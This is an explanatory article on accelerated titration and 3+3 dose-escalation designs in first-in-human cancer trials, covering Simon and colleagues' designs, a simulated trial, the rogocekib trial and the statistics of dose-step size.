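# Accelerated titration in first-in-human drug trials, and whether AI scaling could take large early steps in the same way

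## Why first doses in cancer trials are low and slow to rise

An accelerated titration design is a plan for raising the dose in the first trial of a new drug in people. The investigators treat one patient at each dose and usually double the dose each time. Once side effects of a set severity appear, they switch to groups of three or more patients and smaller increases. Simon, Freidlin and colleagues proposed the design for cancer trials in 1997, in *Accelerated Titration Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials in Oncology*, as a faster alternative to the conventional method.

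In drug testing in people, phase 1 trials are used to find a dose, and phase 2 trials test whether the drug affects the disease at that dose. A first-in-human trial is a phase 1 trial that starts from animal data alone, and its main result is the recommended phase 2 dose.

Most kinds of drug are first tested in healthy volunteers. Cancer drugs usually aren't, because many of them are toxic enough to seriously harm a healthy person, who would gain nothing from taking them. Investigators instead usually recruit cancer patients for whom the standard treatments have failed, as *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials* (Saxena, Rubens and colleagues, 2022) describes. Such patients are rare, so the trials are small and have no comparison group. Because the patients are already ill, doctors often can't tell whether a mild symptom comes from the drug or the tumour. Most patients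 join in the hope of being helped, so a dose too low to work is a real loss to them.

### Toxicity grades, DLT and MTD

Oncologists grade side effects as 0 (none), 1 (mild), 2 (moderate), 3 (severe), 4 (life-threatening) or 5 (fatal). Simon and colleagues combined grades 0 and 1 because it is hard to tell whether the drug caused a mild abnormality in a cancer patient.

A dose-limiting toxicity, or DLT, is a side effect that counts against raising the dose further. It is usually grade 3 or worse, but the exact list differs between trials, and investigators must write it into the protocol before the first patient starts. Simon and colleagues, for example, did not count a grade 3 fall in neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) as a DLT if the patient had no fever or infection with it. According to *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials* (Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu, 2009),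 investigators typically count only what happens in the first course of treatment. This keeps the trial moving, but it means that harm which builds up over several courses does not affect the decision to raise the dose.

Dose escalation is meant to stop at the maximum tolerated dose, or MTD. In American trials this is the highest dose at which no more than about a third of patients have a DLT. Investigators in Europe and Japan have used the same term for the lowest dose at which a third or more do, which Le Tourneau and colleagues call a misnomer because that dose is not tolerable. The two definitions can still lead to the same recommended dose for phase 2. Suppose one patient in six has a DLT at the fifth dose level and three in six at the sixth. American investigators would call level five the MTD and recommend it for phase 2. European investigators would call level six the MTD and recommend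 the level below it, also level five.

The reasoning for aiming at the highest dose patients can tolerate comes from cytotoxic drugs, the classic chemotherapies that kill dividing cells. Oncologists assume that both the benefit and the toxicity of these drugs rise with dose, so the highest tolerable dose should also be the one most likely to shrink a tumour. The argument is weaker for newer drugs aimed at a particular molecule, which may work at doses that cause little toxicity.

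### Where the first dose comes from

When Simon and colleagues wrote their paper, investigators usually started at one tenth of the dose that kills 10% of animals (the LD10) in the most sensitive species tested. They divided by ten in case people were more sensitive than the animals.

Current practice is based on the S9 guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), the body through which regulators and drug companies agree on common testing requirements. The FDA published it as *S9 Nonclinical Evaluation for Anticancer Pharmaceuticals* (2010), and the European Medicines Agency published it as *ICH guideline S9 on nonclinical evaluation for anticancer pharmaceuticals* (2010), which took effect in May 2010. S9 covers trials in patients with advanced cancer, while trials that enrol healthy volunteers fall under a different guideline.

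Under S9, the first dose should be reasonably safe but high enough to be expected to have some pharmacological effect. For small molecules (ordinary chemical drugs, not antibodies or other biological products), a common approach is to start at one tenth of the dose that is *severely toxic* to 10% of rodents. If a non-rodent species is the better guide to humans, the starting dose is one sixth of the highest dose that caused no deaths, life-threatening toxicity or irreversible findings. Investigators usually convert doses between species by body surface area, so if 60 milligrams per square metre was severely toxic to 10% of rats, the first patients would get 6 milligrams per square metre. Severe toxicity normally sets in below the lethal dose, so this newer rule should, if anything, be more cautious than the one based on lethal doses in the same animals.

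For biological products that stimulate the immune system, S9 instead advises considering the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect, called the minimally anticipated biological effect level (MABEL). In a set of questions and answers on S9, ICH (2018) extended this option to small molecules when there is concern about the drug's mechanism, its target or the relevance of the animal models.

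The text of S9 has otherwise not changed since 2009, though American regulators have drafted guidance on related questions. In May, the FDA (2026) issued a draft that would cut animal studies for some cancer drugs, for instance by accepting one relevant species instead of two. The agency describes the draft as a supplement to ICH guidance, and its title limits it to biologics and conjugated products (drugs joined to a carrier such as an antibody), so it appears to leave the one-tenth rule for small molecules unchanged. In another draft, the FDA encourages developers to choose first doses with computer models of the drug's biology, mainly for products that call for the MABEL approach, and says it wants to move away from basing that choice on animal toxicology.

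Animal data constrain a trial's starting dose much more than its highest dose. Under S9, the highest dose given to animals does not generally limit how high a dose investigators may give patients with cancer. The trial design determines how they raise the dose.

### The 3+3 rule

The conventional design goes by the name of 3+3. Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, trace it to a book chapter that came out of a clinical pharmacology course in Brussels in May 1972. A cohort is the group of patients who start treatment at the same dose level, and in a 3+3 trial it has three members, who typically enter a week or more apart. The investigators watch all three through one course of treatment and then do what the count of DLTs prescribes:

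| Patients treated at this dose | Patients with a DLT | What the investigators do next |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | Treat three patients at the next higher dose |
| 3 | 1 | Treat three more at the same dose |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | Stop going up; treat three more at the next lower dose, unless six have already had it |
| 6 | 1 | Treat three patients at the next higher dose |
| 6 | 2 or more | Stop going up; fill the next lower dose to six, as above |

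Simon and colleagues describe this version. In a simpler one, the trial ends when the second DLT occurs. In both, each patient normally stays at the dose they started on, or moves to a lower one after a bad reaction. Raising the dose of someone already in the trial, called intrapatient escalation, is usually against the rules.

The increases follow a "modified Fibonacci" series. The second dose is 100% higher than the first, the next increases are 67%, 50% and 40%, and every one after that is 33%. (The series only loosely resembles the Fibonacci numbers, whose increases settle at about 62%.) If the starting dose is 1, the levels are 1, 2, 3.3, 5, 7, 9.3, 12.4 and so on. The percentage increases are largest at the start, when investigators expect doses to be well below toxic levels. They then shrink on a schedule fixed in advance, and nothing that happens to the patients can make them larger.

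How good is the rule at telling a safe dose from a bad one? If each patient at some dose has a probability $p$ of a DLT, the investigators go past that dose when none of the first three has one, or when exactly one does and none of the next three. Saxena and colleagues give the two ingredients, from work by Lin and Shih, and together they make

$$(1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2 \times (1-p)^3.$$

This probability is 91% for $p$ = 10%, 60% for 25%, and 17% for 50%. A trial would therefore escalate past a dose that half of all patients cannot tolerate about one time in six. A long series of small steps also raises the chance of the opposite mistake, which is stopping too early. If each of ten successive low doses gave a patient a 5% risk of a DLT, about a quarter of trials would stop at one of them, well below the target dose.

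Three or six patients are too few to estimate the rate of DLTs precisely. Jaki and colleagues calculate that when one patient in three has a DLT, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate (roughly, the range of rates that fit the result) runs from 0.8% to 90.6%. With two in six, it still runs from 4.3% to 77.7%. The 3+3 rule also bases each decision only on results at the current dose, ignoring those at other doses.

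### What the slow climb costs

If a drug's MTD is about ninety times the starting dose, the modified Fibonacci series needs thirteen increases to reach it. At least 39 patients, in thirteen cohorts of three, therefore receive lower doses first. With three-week courses and patients entering a week apart, each cohort takes five weeks, so investigators reach the MTD after about 65 weeks if recruitment never stalls.

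Some drugs need far fewer dose levels than others. Le Tourneau and colleagues tabulated the first trials of 25 cancer drugs that the FDA later approved. Of the 21 trials with a conventional design, more than half went through six or more dose levels. Temozolomide took 15 levels and 51 patients, while irinotecan took 4 levels and 17 patients. Investigators cannot know beforehand how many levels a drug will need, because they run the trial to find out how far the MTD is from the starting dose.

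Simon and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 20 real phase 1 trials of nine drugs and used it to simulate new trials. The conventional design needed an average of 39.9 patients, 23.3 of whom could expect at most mild toxicity over three courses. For a cytotoxic drug, that is a fair sign that the dose was too low. The number is a little high, because their version of the conventional design used 40% increases from the beginning, and the larger early steps of the Fibonacci series would typically require one or two fewer cohorts.

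Simon and colleagues concede that most patients in phase 1 trials would not have benefited even at the MTD, so it would be wrong to assume that all 23 missed a cure. They argue only that a dose far below the MTD probably reduces whatever chance of benefit a patient had. They also object that when each patient stays at one dose and investigators count only DLTs, they learn almost nothing about cumulative toxicity or how much patients differ in what they can tolerate.

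Jaki and colleagues compare the 3+3 design with Bayesian designs, which use a statistical model to choose each dose from all the results so far. They cite work by Rogatko and colleagues in which 35% of patients got the optimal dose under 3+3, compared with 55% under the Bayesian designs. Yet 96.7% of the phase 1 cancer trials published in 2007 and 2008 used 3+3. A doctor can apply the 3+3 rule from a sheet of paper, without a statistician, and Jaki and colleagues suspect that this simplicity may be the only reason the design is so common.

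### Two things to change, and who had tried

A designer can speed up dose escalation without switching from a rule-based design to a model-based one, by treating fewer patients at each dose or taking larger steps. In the ninety-fold example, keeping the Fibonacci steps but treating one patient per level cuts the number of patients from 39 to 13. Keeping cohorts of three but doubling the dose each time cuts it to 21, because seven doublings are enough. Making both changes cuts it to seven.

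The first change loses little information, because there was so little to begin with. By the same kind of calculation as Jaki's, three patients without a DLT are compatible with a true rate as high as 71%, and one patient without a DLT with a rate as high as 97.5%. Neither result is reassuring without other grounds for thinking the dose is low. But the loss is serious close to the MTD, because a dose that half of patients cannot tolerate has a one in two chance of being judged safe after a single patient, compared with one in six under 3+3. Single patients make sense only while the dose is far below the MTD, so a designer who uses them needs a way to notice when it no longer is.

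Simon and colleagues credit several predecessors with partial solutions. Jerry Collins, one of their co-authors, had proposed in 1986 that investigators use the amount of drug in the blood to guide dose increases. They would measure total exposure over time (the area under the concentration curve) in mice at the LD10 and treat that as the target in humans. They could raise the dose in large steps while patients' exposure was far below the target. The method requires a sensitive, quick blood assay, and it works only if mice and people react alike to the same concentration. Le Tourneau and colleagues note that it never came into wide use.

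In 1989, Barry Storer suggested treating one patient at each dose level until the first DLT. He also proposed defining the MTD as the dose that causes a DLT in a stated share of patients, such as 25%, and estimating it from a curve fitted to the results. Because his design slowed escalation only after a DLT, a patient had to suffer serious toxicity before the investigators became more careful.

Outside cancer research, Lewis Sheiner and his colleagues argued for titration in diseases that stay stable over time. In titration, the doctor raises each patient's dose until the desired effect appears. Each patient then supplies results at several doses, and with the right analysis these results show how much patients differ. Nobody had worked out how to apply this approach to phase 1 cancer trials, where patients' condition is seldom stable and investigators watch for harm.

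Neither Storer nor Collins specified what to do with a patient after the first course, and neither used toxicity milder than a DLT. Simon and colleagues addressed both points. They combined the single-patient stage with doubled doses and intrapatient escalation, and they used moderate (grade 2) toxicity to help decide when the fast part of the trial should end.

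## How an accelerated titration trial runs, patient by patient

Simon and colleagues compared four designs, which investigators still refer to by number. Design 1, included for comparison, is the conventional 3+3 rule with a 40% dose increase at every step. Designs 2, 3 and 4 begin with an accelerated phase, in which one new patient starts at each dose level. Each has a switch rule, an event specified in the protocol that ends the accelerated phase.

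| Design | New patients per dose at first | Dose increase at first | Switch rule | After the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three, or six if one has a DLT | 40% | None | No switch |
| 2 | One | 40% | First DLT or second grade 2 toxicity, counting first courses only | Two more patients at the current dose, then design 1 |
| 3 | One | 96% (two 40% steps at once) | First DLT or second grade 2 toxicity, counting first courses only | Two more patients at the current dose, then design 1 |
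| 4 | One | 96% (two 40% steps at once) | First DLT or second grade 2 toxicity, counting every course | Two more patients at the current dose, then design 1 |

All four designs use the same series of dose levels, each 40% above the one before. In designs 3 and 4, the investigators skip every other level during the accelerated phase, so each new dose is 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96 times the last, or nearly double.

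The two grade 2 toxicities can differ in kind and occur at different doses. If one patient has moderate nausea at the third level and another has a moderate rash at the seventh, the accelerated phase ends. Investigators let the first one pass because the illness may have caused it. Simon and colleagues' abstract refers to two patients with grade 2 toxicity, but their appendix refers to the second instance of it. Under design 4, one patient with moderate toxicity in two successive courses would fit the appendix's wording but not the abstract's, so the protocol has to specify which applies.

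When the accelerated phase ends, the newest patient becomes the first member of a cohort of three, and two more patients start at the same dose. If the first patient's DLT ended the phase and neither of the other two has a DLT, the investigators treat three more patients at that dose before going higher. If moderate toxicity ended the phase and none of the three has a DLT, the next cohort starts at a dose 40% higher. From then on, only DLTs in the first course affect the dose for new patients.

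### Doses for patients already in the trial

A patient who completes the first course usually receives more courses until the tumour grows or the side effects become too severe. Simon and colleagues defined two options for these later courses.

| Worst toxicity in the last course | Next dose under option A | Next dose under option B |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 0–1 | Same | Higher |
| Grade 2 | Same | Same |
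| Grade 3 or worse | One level lower | One level lower |

Option A is the usual practice in conventional trials. Option B is intrapatient escalation, in which patients move up two dose levels at a time during the accelerated phase of designs 3 and 4, and one level at all other times. Reductions are always one level. A patient who tolerated 10 mg, moved up to 19.6 mg and then had a DLT would therefore get 14 mg next, which is still 40% more than the last dose they tolerated. This seldom arises in practice because a patient with a DLT generally leaves the trial, according to the book chapter *Accelerated Titration Designs* (Dancey, Freidlin and Rubinstein, 2006).

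Investigators can combine either option with any of the four designs, and they name the combination by number and letter, such as 4B. Option A is more cautious for a drug that might do cumulative harm, but it keeps the first patients at doses that are probably too low to help them.

Both options require more careful grading of side effects than a 3+3 trial does. In a 3+3 trial, investigators only decide whether a side effect is a DLT. In an accelerated design, they must also separate mild from moderate toxicity, and Simon and colleagues advise defining both boundaries for each organ system. The investigators must then track every patient's grade and dose over several courses. The National Cancer Institute (NCI), the American government agency where most of the designers worked, offered a spreadsheet program to manage the dose assignments.

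### A simulated trial of 26 patients

Simon and colleagues illustrated design 4B with one trial simulated from their statistical model, using values fitted to a real trial of the cancer drug chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide. A new patient enters at the start of each course, and every patient stays for three courses. The table below shows the dose level each of the first six patients receives in each period. Toxicity is grade 0–1 unless marked.

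| Period | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Patient 4 | Patient 5 | Patient 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | | | |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | | | | |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | | | |
| 4 | | 7 | 7 | 7 | | |
| 5 | | | 9 | 9 (grade 2) | 9 | |
| 6 | | | | 9 | 11 | 11 (grade 2) |

Patient 1 tolerates level 1, so patient 2 starts at level 3 and patient 1 moves up to level 3 too. This continues until period 5, when patient 4 has moderate toxicity in her second course, at level 9. She stays at that level for her third course and has no further trouble. Patient 5 has tolerated level 9, so patient 6 starts at level 11. She has the trial's second moderate toxicity, which ends the accelerated phase at about 29 times the starting dose.

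Only one new patient starts at each level, but by period 3 three patients are taking the same dose at the same time, as many as in a 3+3 cohort. In period 5, patients 3, 4 and 5 all receive level 9. Under design 3, the investigators would consider only patient 5's result when applying the switch rule, because the other two are past their first course. They would have ignored patient 4's reaction and counted patient 6's as the first, and the next patient would have started at level 13, or 57 times the starting dose. Under design 4, they also count results from later courses, so the accelerated phase ends one double step sooner.

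This protection weakens if patients leave early, and many do because their tumours grow. Patients in two recent NCI trials completed a median of two courses (O'Sullivan Coyne, Kummar and colleagues, 2025, *Phase 1 studies of the indenoisoquinolines LMP776 and LMP744*). To address this weakness, Simon and colleagues suggested an extra condition for trials with few courses per patient, and Dancey and colleagues later made it part of design 4. After the first moderate toxicity, the accelerated phase may continue only if two other patients have received that dose or a higher one, in any course, without moderate or worse toxicity. If fewer than two have, the investigators must start one or two more patients at that dose.

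The condition would have changed nothing in the simulated trial, because patients 3 and 5 tolerated level 9 in the same period that patient 4 reacted to it. If every patient had instead left after one course, and patient 5 had been the first to have moderate toxicity, at level 9, two more patients would have had to start at level 9 before anyone went higher. If either had also had moderate toxicity, that second instance would have ended the accelerated phase.

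After the switch, patients 7 and 8 join patient 6 at level 11, and the trial continues in cohorts with single 40% steps.

| Level | Multiple of starting dose | New patients | Toxicity above grade 1 in the first course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 29 | 6–8 | One grade 2 |
| 12 | 40 | 9–11 | None |
| 13 | 57 | 12–14 | Two grade 2 |
| 14 | 79 | 15–17 | None |
| 15 | 111 | 18–23 | Three grade 2, one grade 3, one grade 4 |
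| 14 again | 79 | 24–26 | None |

At level 15, patient 19 has a grade 3 toxicity, so the investigators expand the cohort from three to six. Patient 22 then has a grade 4 toxicity. Two DLTs at one level stop the escalation, and three more patients start at level 14, for a total of six at that level. None of the six has a DLT in the first course, so level 14 becomes the recommended phase 2 dose, after 26 patients. It is thirteen steps above the starting dose, or about 79 times that dose (1.4<sup>13</sup>).

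The accelerated trial treated five patients before anyone started at level 11. A conventional trial with the same 40% steps would have treated 30, three on each of levels 1 to 10. From level 11 on, the two designs use the same number of patients.

Nobody in this trial had worse than moderate toxicity during the accelerated phase. Five patients did later, all at level 14 or above, and three of them only after the investigators had raised their individual doses. Patient 10 started at level 12 and had a grade 3 toxicity in her third course, at level 14. The investigators later recommended level 14, but her reaction did not count against it because it came after her first course. Patient 18 had a grade 3 toxicity at level 17, although no new patient started above level 15.

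Patient 25 shows a gap in the rules. She started at level 14, after two DLTs had ended escalation at level 15. That limit applied only to new patients' starting doses, so when she tolerated her first course, option B moved her up to level 15, where she had a grade 4 toxicity. Some real trials raise a patient's dose only to a level that at least one new patient has already tried. That rule would have kept patient 18 at level 15, but it would not have protected patient 25, because six new patients had already started at level 15. Dancey and colleagues call this rule stricter and more cumbersome, but say it helps investigators separate the immediate effects of a dose from those that build up over several courses. They also advise basing escalation on newly recruited patients, with a minimum number at each level. One reason is that patients who reach a dose by moving up have already shown they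 can tolerate a lower one.

The trial recommended level 14, a dose little more than a third of the true MTD. Because the trial is artificial, its true toxicity rates are known. The parameters that Simon and colleagues used imply a DLT risk in the first course of about 5% at level 14, 9% at level 15 and 24% at level 17. They defined the true MTD as the highest level with a risk below 25%, which makes it level 17, at 218 times the starting dose. The trial stopped early through bad luck, since at a 9% risk, two or more DLTs among six patients happen only about one time in ten. The error arose in the 3+3 part of the trial, not in the accelerated phase.

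Later courses can help correct such an error, because intrapatient escalation provides more data at high doses. Six patients started at level 14, but twelve received it at some point. Simon and colleagues fitted their model to all the courses and estimated a 22% risk of grade 3 or worse toxicity at level 16. They judged level 16 or 17 reasonable for an average patient, level 19 for one who tolerates the drug unusually well, and level 14 or 15 for a sensitive one. Any single dose would therefore be too high for some patients and too low for others.

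### How real trials change the rules

Dancey and colleagues found 36 published trials that had used these designs by 2005. Eighteen used design 4, ten design 3 and six design 2. Sixteen of the 36 did not allow intrapatient escalation, the feature that gives the designs the name "titration". Investigators most often changed the dose steps after the switch, typically using increases of 15–30% instead of the original 40%. Others changed the switch rule, ending the accelerated phase at the first toxicity of any kind or at a dose fixed in advance, such as the equivalent of the highest dose that mice tolerated. Dancey and colleagues took these changes as a sign that investigators still worried about the safety of the original rules.

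More recent protocols contain similar changes. *Safety, pharmacokinetics, and pharmacodynamic properties of oral DEBIO1143 (AT-406)* describes a trial in which the investigators used single-patient cohorts and doubled the dose until a patient had a drug-related grade 2 toxicity in the first course. They then enrolled patients in cohorts of three and raised the dose by 50% at each step. They switched after one fewer moderate toxicity than design 3 requires, but took somewhat larger steps afterwards.

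*Protocol of a first-in-human clinical trial* sets out a more elaborate plan for CC-3, an antibody that binds to both tumour cells and T cells (a type of immune cell). The first patient gets 50 micrograms. The investigators watch each patient for 21 days before a safety committee chooses the next dose, and the committee can add up to two patients at any level if it wants more data. Patients at the same level start at least 72 hours apart, so that the investigators can detect cytokine release syndrome, a dangerous immune overreaction, in one patient before treating the next. Any of four events ends the accelerated phase:

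- a side effect of grade 2 or worse, unless the disease or some other outside cause is clearly responsible
- a DLT
- a dose of 800 micrograms or more
- a decision by the safety committee.

The dose limit ends the accelerated phase at sixteen times the starting dose, even if no patient has had any toxicity. After the switch, each patient first receives the last dose that proved safe, as preparation. In the second week, the patient moves to the dose that triggered the switch. Every patient's dose rises on this fixed schedule, whereas under option B it rises only after a full course at the lower dose.

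An accelerated design does not guarantee much acceleration. O'Sullivan Coyne and colleagues explicitly used Simon's designs in their two trials, design 4 for the drug LMP776 and design 3 for the related drug LMP744. In the LMP744 trial, seven patients covered the five lowest dose levels. In the LMP776 trial, the two lowest levels alone took eight patients, so the accelerated phase presumably ended almost immediately.

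### The rogocekib trial

Rogocekib is a tablet that blocks a family of enzymes involved in splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin RNA before using it to make proteins. *Phase I Study of Rogocekib* (Sato, Katsuya and colleagues, 2026) reports its first trial in people with solid tumours, which took place in Japan. Patients took the drug twice a week in four-week courses. The investigators planned to treat one patient at each dose level until someone had a side effect of grade 2 or worse. They would then consult a safety committee, add two patients and continue with the 3+3 rule.

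| Dose (mg, twice a week) | Increase | Patients | Patients with a DLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | – | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 40 | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 70 | 75% | 1 | 0 |
| 105 | 50% | 3 | 0 |
| 140 | 33% | 6 | 1 |
| 175 | 25% | 3 | 1 |

One patient received 70 mg and three received 105 mg, so the event that triggered the switch probably occurred in the first patient at 105 mg. The first four levels took four patients, compared with at least twelve under 3+3. From 70 mg onwards, every step added 35 mg, so each step was a smaller percentage increase than the last.

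Blood measurements from the accelerated phase show how little one patient can reveal about a dose. Over the first day, the patient at 40 mg had about four times the total drug exposure of the patient at 20 mg. The patient at 70 mg had about a fifth less exposure than the patient at 40 mg, despite taking a 75% higher dose. Exposure rose with dose across the trial as a whole, but patients on the same dose differed so much that the average at 140 mg was slightly below the average at 105 mg.

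At 175 mg, one patient had moderate nausea and vomiting soon after the first dose, and moderate diarrhoea 12 to 14 hours after it. This led to severe dehydration with low blood pressure and breathlessness. The 3+3 rule required three more patients at that dose, but the safety committee advised against it, partly because the reaction was so severe and partly because exposure varied widely between patients. The protocol allowed the committee to depart from the rule, so the investigators returned to 140 mg and brought that group to six. One of the six had a DLT, because low platelets (the cells that help blood to clot) and low potassium forced two interruptions in treatment. After 16 patients, the investigators set the MTD at 140 mg, fourteen times the starting dose.

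Sato and colleagues then treated 30 more patients in three expansion cohorts of ten to learn more about possible recommended doses. One cohort took 105 mg twice a week, another 70 mg twice a week and the third 105 mg once a week. The researchers consider all three regimens candidates for the recommended dose and did not choose one. Tumours shrank substantially in three of the 46 patients, one each at 40, 70 and 105 mg twice a week. The patient at 40 mg was the only one treated at that level. Her tumours shrank on less than a third of the MTD, although patients in the accelerated phase are usually assumed to get too little drug to benefit.

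Two patients died, and the investigators could not rule out the drug as a cause. One, in the 140 mg group, died of septic shock from a bile duct infection on day 46. The other, in the expansion cohort on 105 mg twice a week, developed a bleeding ulcer of the oesophagus on day 5, after the second dose, and died of multiple organ failure on day 8. Neither death counted as a DLT, because the investigators recorded DLTs only during the first 28 days and did not assess them in the expansion cohorts. Both deaths occurred after the accelerated phase, at doses that the investigators had already tested in cohorts of three or six.

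A rule that counts only first-course toxicity misses events like the death on day 46, but a longer observation period would not have changed the MTD. Sato and colleagues list severe drug-related toxicity in only one of the six patients at 140 mg, so the patient who died must have been the one who had already had the DLT, and the count would still have been one in six. Under the 3+3 rule, a patient with a DLT counts once, whether the toxicity is a reversible fall in potassium or a death. It is also uncertain how much the drug contributed to the death, because scans had shown signs of a bile duct problem before treatment and there was no autopsy.

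The death occurred on day 8, within the first course, so a similar death during escalation would have been seen. The investigators had treated too few patients at 105 mg to expect such an event before the expansion began. Of the 13 patients who took 105 mg twice a week, one died. If the true risk were one in 13, a group of three patients would have no such death 79% of the time, and a group of six 62% of the time. Animal studies had given no specific warning of damage to the oesophagus, and no other patient in the trial had an ulcer. A rule triggered by moderate toxicity can't help much against a rare reaction that kills within days.

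A reader who looked only at the DLTs would not have learned of either death. In 2022, *A first-in-human phase I study of CTX-712* (the drug's earlier name), by Shimizu, Yonemori and colleagues, reported the MTD and the two patients with DLTs and called the safety profile "acceptable", but did not mention any deaths. By then all 16 patients in the escalation and ten in an expansion cohort had enrolled, so the death at 140 mg had almost certainly occurred.

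Besides the death on day 46, there may have been one other late harm. The single patient at 70 mg developed acute myeloid leukaemia and a related bone marrow disorder. The investigators classed both as drug-related, but neither counted as a DLT. Cancers of this kind usually appear months or years after a toxic treatment, and this patient had already been through at least four lines of therapy, so an earlier drug may have been the cause. None of the four patients who took rogocekib for more than a year had a drug-related side effect above grade 2.

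## How large a dose step can safely be

Larger dose increases reduce the number of steps most when a trial starts far below the doses of interest. Raising the dose $R$-fold in steps that each multiply it by $r$ takes $\ln R / \ln r$ steps, rounded up. A 30-fold range takes 5 doublings or 11 steps of 40%. The modified Fibonacci series, whose increases shrink from 100% to 33%, takes 10 steps.

| Step | Steps to cover a 30-fold range | Patients at lower doses, one per level | Patients at lower doses, three per level | Weeks, one per level | Weeks, three per level |
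|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| Modified Fibonacci | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| 40% | 11 | 11 | 33 | 33 | 55 |

The times in weeks are based on three-week courses and patients who enter a week apart. Treating one patient per level instead of three cuts the number of patients by two-thirds but the time by only 40%, because the investigators must still watch the last patient at each level through a full course. Doubling the dose at each step instead of raising it by 40% cuts both the number of patients and the time by more than half.

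A thirty-fold dose range is fairly wide. In the 36 accelerated trials that Dancey and colleagues reviewed, the highest dose was typically 16 times the lowest, with ratios from 2 to 320. Covering a 16-fold range takes four doublings or nine steps of 40%. *Reverse swing‐M, phase 1 study of repurposing mebendazole in recurrent high‐grade glioma* describes a trial with exactly this range, in which investigators tested an old worm treatment against brain tumours. They used design 4 and planned doses of 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 mg three times a day. They went no higher because the top dose meant taking 48 tablets a day.

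The Fibonacci row shows only the nominal steps. Penel and Kramar (2012), in *What does a modified-Fibonacci dose-escalation actually correspond to?*, checked the doses in 81 trials whose investigators claimed to follow the series. The median dose passed 30 times the starting dose at the twelfth level, one level later than in the series, and only three trials got that far. The highest dose at that level was 2,048 times the starting dose, or eleven doublings, so at least one of these trials apparently doubled the dose at every step. Penel and Kramar recommend dropping the term "modified Fibonacci" and listing the doses.

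### When a step can skip the warning

Suppose first that every patient reacts in the same way every time. Moderate toxicity begins at a dose $W$ and serious harm at a higher dose $H$. If a patient has just taken dose $d$ without a warning, $d$ must be below $W$. The next dose, $rd$, is then below $rW$, and it cannot reach $H$ as long as

$$r \le \frac{H}{W}.$$

The ratio $H/W$ measures the gap between warning and harm. If moderate toxicity begins at 100 mg and serious harm at 300 mg, the ratio is three. Doubling the dose from 90 mg takes the patient to 180 mg, where the investigators see moderate toxicity and know to slow down. A fourfold step from 90 mg takes the patient to 360 mg, causing serious harm before the investigators have seen any warning.

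A step larger than the gap does not always skip the warning, because a dose may still fall between $W$ and $H$. If the starting dose is equally likely to lie anywhere relative to $W$ on a logarithmic scale, the chance of skipping is $1 - \ln(H/W)/\ln r$. For a doubling, that is 51% when the gap is 1.4 and 15% when it is 1.8. A trial that slows down only at the second moderate toxicity needs two doses between $W$ and $H$, so $r^2$ must be no larger than the gap, and doubling requires a gap of at least four.

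Regulators give similar advice without the formula. Under the S9 guideline published by the European Medicines Agency, investigators should consider dose increases smaller than doubling if, in animals, either severe toxicity rose steeply with dose or no milder effect preceded it. In the second case there is no $W$ below $H$, so no increase satisfies the condition. Smaller steps still help because they limit how far above $H$ the first harmful dose can be.

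The European Medicines Agency, in its broader guideline on first-in-human and other early trials of all kinds of drug, asks investigators to state the largest permitted dose increase in the protocol. It asks them to consider how steep the toxicity curve is, how uncertain that estimate is, and how reliably they can detect side effects before these become serious or irreversible. The agency also recommends smaller steps if the amount of drug in the blood may rise faster than the dose. If exposure grew with the 1.5th power of the dose, doubling the dose would multiply exposure by 2.8, and the gap would have to be at least that large when measured in exposure.

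### A model that includes chance

Real patients differ from one another, and the same patient can react differently to the same dose in two courses. The model that Simon and colleagues fitted to 20 trials allows for both. It gives each course of treatment a score $y$ for the severity of its worst toxicity:

$$y = \ln(d + aD) + b + e$$

- $d$ is the dose in this course. Because of the logarithm, every doubling adds the same amount to the score, whether it is from 1 to 2 mg or from 50 to 100 mg.
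- $D$ is the total dose from all earlier courses, and $a$ is the fraction of it that still counts. If $a$ is zero, the drug has no cumulative toxicity.
- $b$ is the patient's own sensitivity. It varies between patients with standard deviation $s_b$, but each patient keeps the same value throughout the trial.
- $e$ is the variation from one course to the next. It takes a new value in every course, with mean zero and standard deviation $s_e$.

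Three thresholds turn the score into a grade. A score below $K_1$ means no or mild toxicity, between $K_1$ and $K_2$ moderate toxicity, between $K_2$ and $K_3$ a DLT, and above $K_3$ toxicity of grade 4 or worse.

The earlier condition is a special case of this model. Without cumulative toxicity or variation between courses, a patient with sensitivity $b$ first has moderate toxicity at a dose of $e^{K_1-b}$ and grade 4 toxicity at $e^{K_3-b}$, where $e$ is about 2.718. Sensitive patients reach both thresholds at lower doses, but the ratio between the two doses is $e^{K_3-K_1}$ for everyone because $b$ cancels out.

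Simon and colleagues assumed that $b$ and $e$ both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), so their sum does too. The probability that a randomly chosen patient has toxicity of grade 2 or worse is therefore

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\ln(d+aD)+m_b-K_1}{\sqrt{s_b^2+s_e^2}}\right),$$

where $m_b$ is the average sensitivity, which they set to zero. $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$: 2% for −2, 16% for −1, 50% for 0 and 84% for 1. Replacing $K_1$ with $K_2$ gives the probability of grade 3 or worse, and replacing it with $K_3$ gives the probability of grade 4 or worse.

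### The same warning from two drugs

Two of the 20 trials show how much the safe step size depends on the drug. One tested 9-aminocamptothecin, a chemotherapy whose main toxicity was bone marrow damage and whose development ended in 1999, according to *Natural Products/Bioactive Compounds as a Source of Anticancer Drugs*. The other tested chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide and supplied the values for the simulated trial of 26 patients described earlier. The thresholds below are counted in 40% steps above each trial's starting dose.

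| | 9-aminocamptothecin (trial 92-108) | Chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide (trial 88-127) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for grade 2 | 6.4 | 13.7 |
| Threshold for grade 3 | 6.88 | 18.3 |
| Threshold for grade 4 | 7.27 | 21.2 |
| Variation between patients, $s_b$ | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Variation between courses, $s_e$ | 0.11 | 0.90 |
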